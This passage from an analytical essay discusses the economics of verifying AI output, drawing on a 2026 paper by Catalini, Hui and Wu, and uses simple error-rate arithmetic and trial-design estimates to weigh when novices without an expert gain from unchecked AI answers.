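The maintainers' problem may spread to much of the economy. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as AI makes work cheap to produce, growth will depend on people's capacity to check it. In their model, handing a task to an AI is safe only if two things are true: the AI can do it for less than a worker's wage, and checking the result costs less than the budget for checking. They write the cost of checking as

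cost of checking = wage × time until feedback ÷ experience

If both earned the same wage, paying someone with a twentieth of a lawyer's experience to check a contract would cost twenty times as much as paying the lawyer. But experts' higher pay can cancel out some or all of what their experience saves. Some checks are slow even for an expert, such as waiting thirty years to see how a pension performs.

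Catalini and colleagues divide tasks by whether AI can do them cheaply and whether people can afford to check them. The dangerous tasks are cheap for AI to do but too expensive to check. A firm will still hand these to AI if someone else pays for the errors, because it spends less on checking when it bears less of the loss. Catalini and colleagues therefore favour strict liability, under which firms pay for the harm their AI causes. The condition that novices should bear the consequences of their own mistakes rests on the same reasoning.

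They also expect people to pay experts more for taking responsibility than for the time they spend reading. That already happens to some extent. Part of a lawyer's fee pays for protection, since a client who follows negligent advice can often sue. An AI's answer usually comes with much less protection.

One warning about having one AI check another is that it creates false confidence if both have the same blind spots. mochenyang similarly argues that a second AI may add little credibility when checking an answer is almost as hard as solving the problem.

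The paper is theoretical and doesn't test its predictions with data. The experience of curl and STOC fits it well, but its claim that human biology limits how easy checking can become is too strong as a general rule. With the files that Sutherland published, a computer can check the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in under four minutes, and Catalini and colleagues count proofs among the easy cases. The judgement that no program supplies remains scarce, such as deciding whether a bug matters or whether a formal statement matches what people meant.

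Catalini and colleagues' most worrying prediction for novices is that fewer of them will become able to check the harder parts of a job if firms give the routine parts to AI. People usually learn to judge work by doing those routine parts for years. The BCG consultants are a small example, since they did better statistical work with AI but learned nothing lasting from it. Catalini and colleagues suggest replacing the lost experience with simulated practice, though they note that this can't take anyone beyond what is already known.

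A novice who wants to become an expert therefore has a reason to do some tasks themselves even when AI could safely do them, but this reason doesn't apply to someone who only wants the result, such as having their photos renamed.

### When there is no expert to ask

The strongest objection to these tests is that they may compare AI with help that a novice can't get. A tenant facing eviction who can't afford a lawyer can't have one review the AI's answer, and an unchecked answer may still be better than none.

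This is right in many cases, and the error rate shows roughly when. Suppose a right answer does a certain amount of good compared with doing nothing, and a wrong answer does some harm. Using the AI unchecked is better on average than doing nothing if

harm from a wrong answer < (1 − *e*) / *e* × good from a right answer

An AI with a 10% error rate does more good than harm on average as long as a wrong answer does less than 9 times as much harm as a right one does good. With a 1% error rate, the limit rises to 99 times. Adding the strong check to the AI with the 10% error rate raises its limit from 9 to about 86, so where a check takes little effort, it is still well worth running.

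Whether an AI's answer is worth using unchecked depends on what happens if the person does nothing. A tenant who doesn't answer an eviction claim may lose automatically, so a bad argument may leave them little worse off. A patient who wonders whether to stop taking their heart tablets is usually safer carrying on until they can ask someone. An AI with the same error rate could therefore be worth using unchecked for the tenant but far too risky for the patient.

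People without an expert can also use a search engine, ask a friend or read a printed guide. The evidence on whether AI beats these is mixed. Chatbots didn't beat people's usual methods in the Oxford trial, and struggling entrepreneurs in Kenya did better with a printed guide than with AI. Both studies used old models, so they don't settle whether current AI would help. But they show that even an AI with a lot of knowledge can fail to help people who have nobody else to ask.

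A randomised trial could test whether a particular use of AI can be given to novices. It would recruit people who have no access to an expert, give some of them a current AI and leave the rest with whatever they would otherwise use. It should measure outcomes, such as whether tenants kept their homes, because people can feel well informed and still do badly. It should also measure burdens on others, such as the time courts spend on cases the AI invented.

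Such a trial would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of tenants who keep their homes. It would need about 2,300 in each to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% in the share who suffer serious harm. A trial that showed a clear average benefit could therefore easily miss a doubling of serious harm.

Even a good result wouldn't justify offering the AI to everyone, because some people would use it instead of an expert they could have seen. Suppose people get the right answer 80% of the time with the AI, 60% on their own and 95% with a lawyer. Using the AI raises the chance of a right answer by 20 percentage points for someone who had no lawyer, but lowers it by 15 for someone who gives one up. The AI would do more good than harm as long as fewer than 57% of its users would otherwise have gone to a lawyer.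 To find out whether that holds, researchers would also have to offer the AI to people who have access to experts and record how many stop consulting them.
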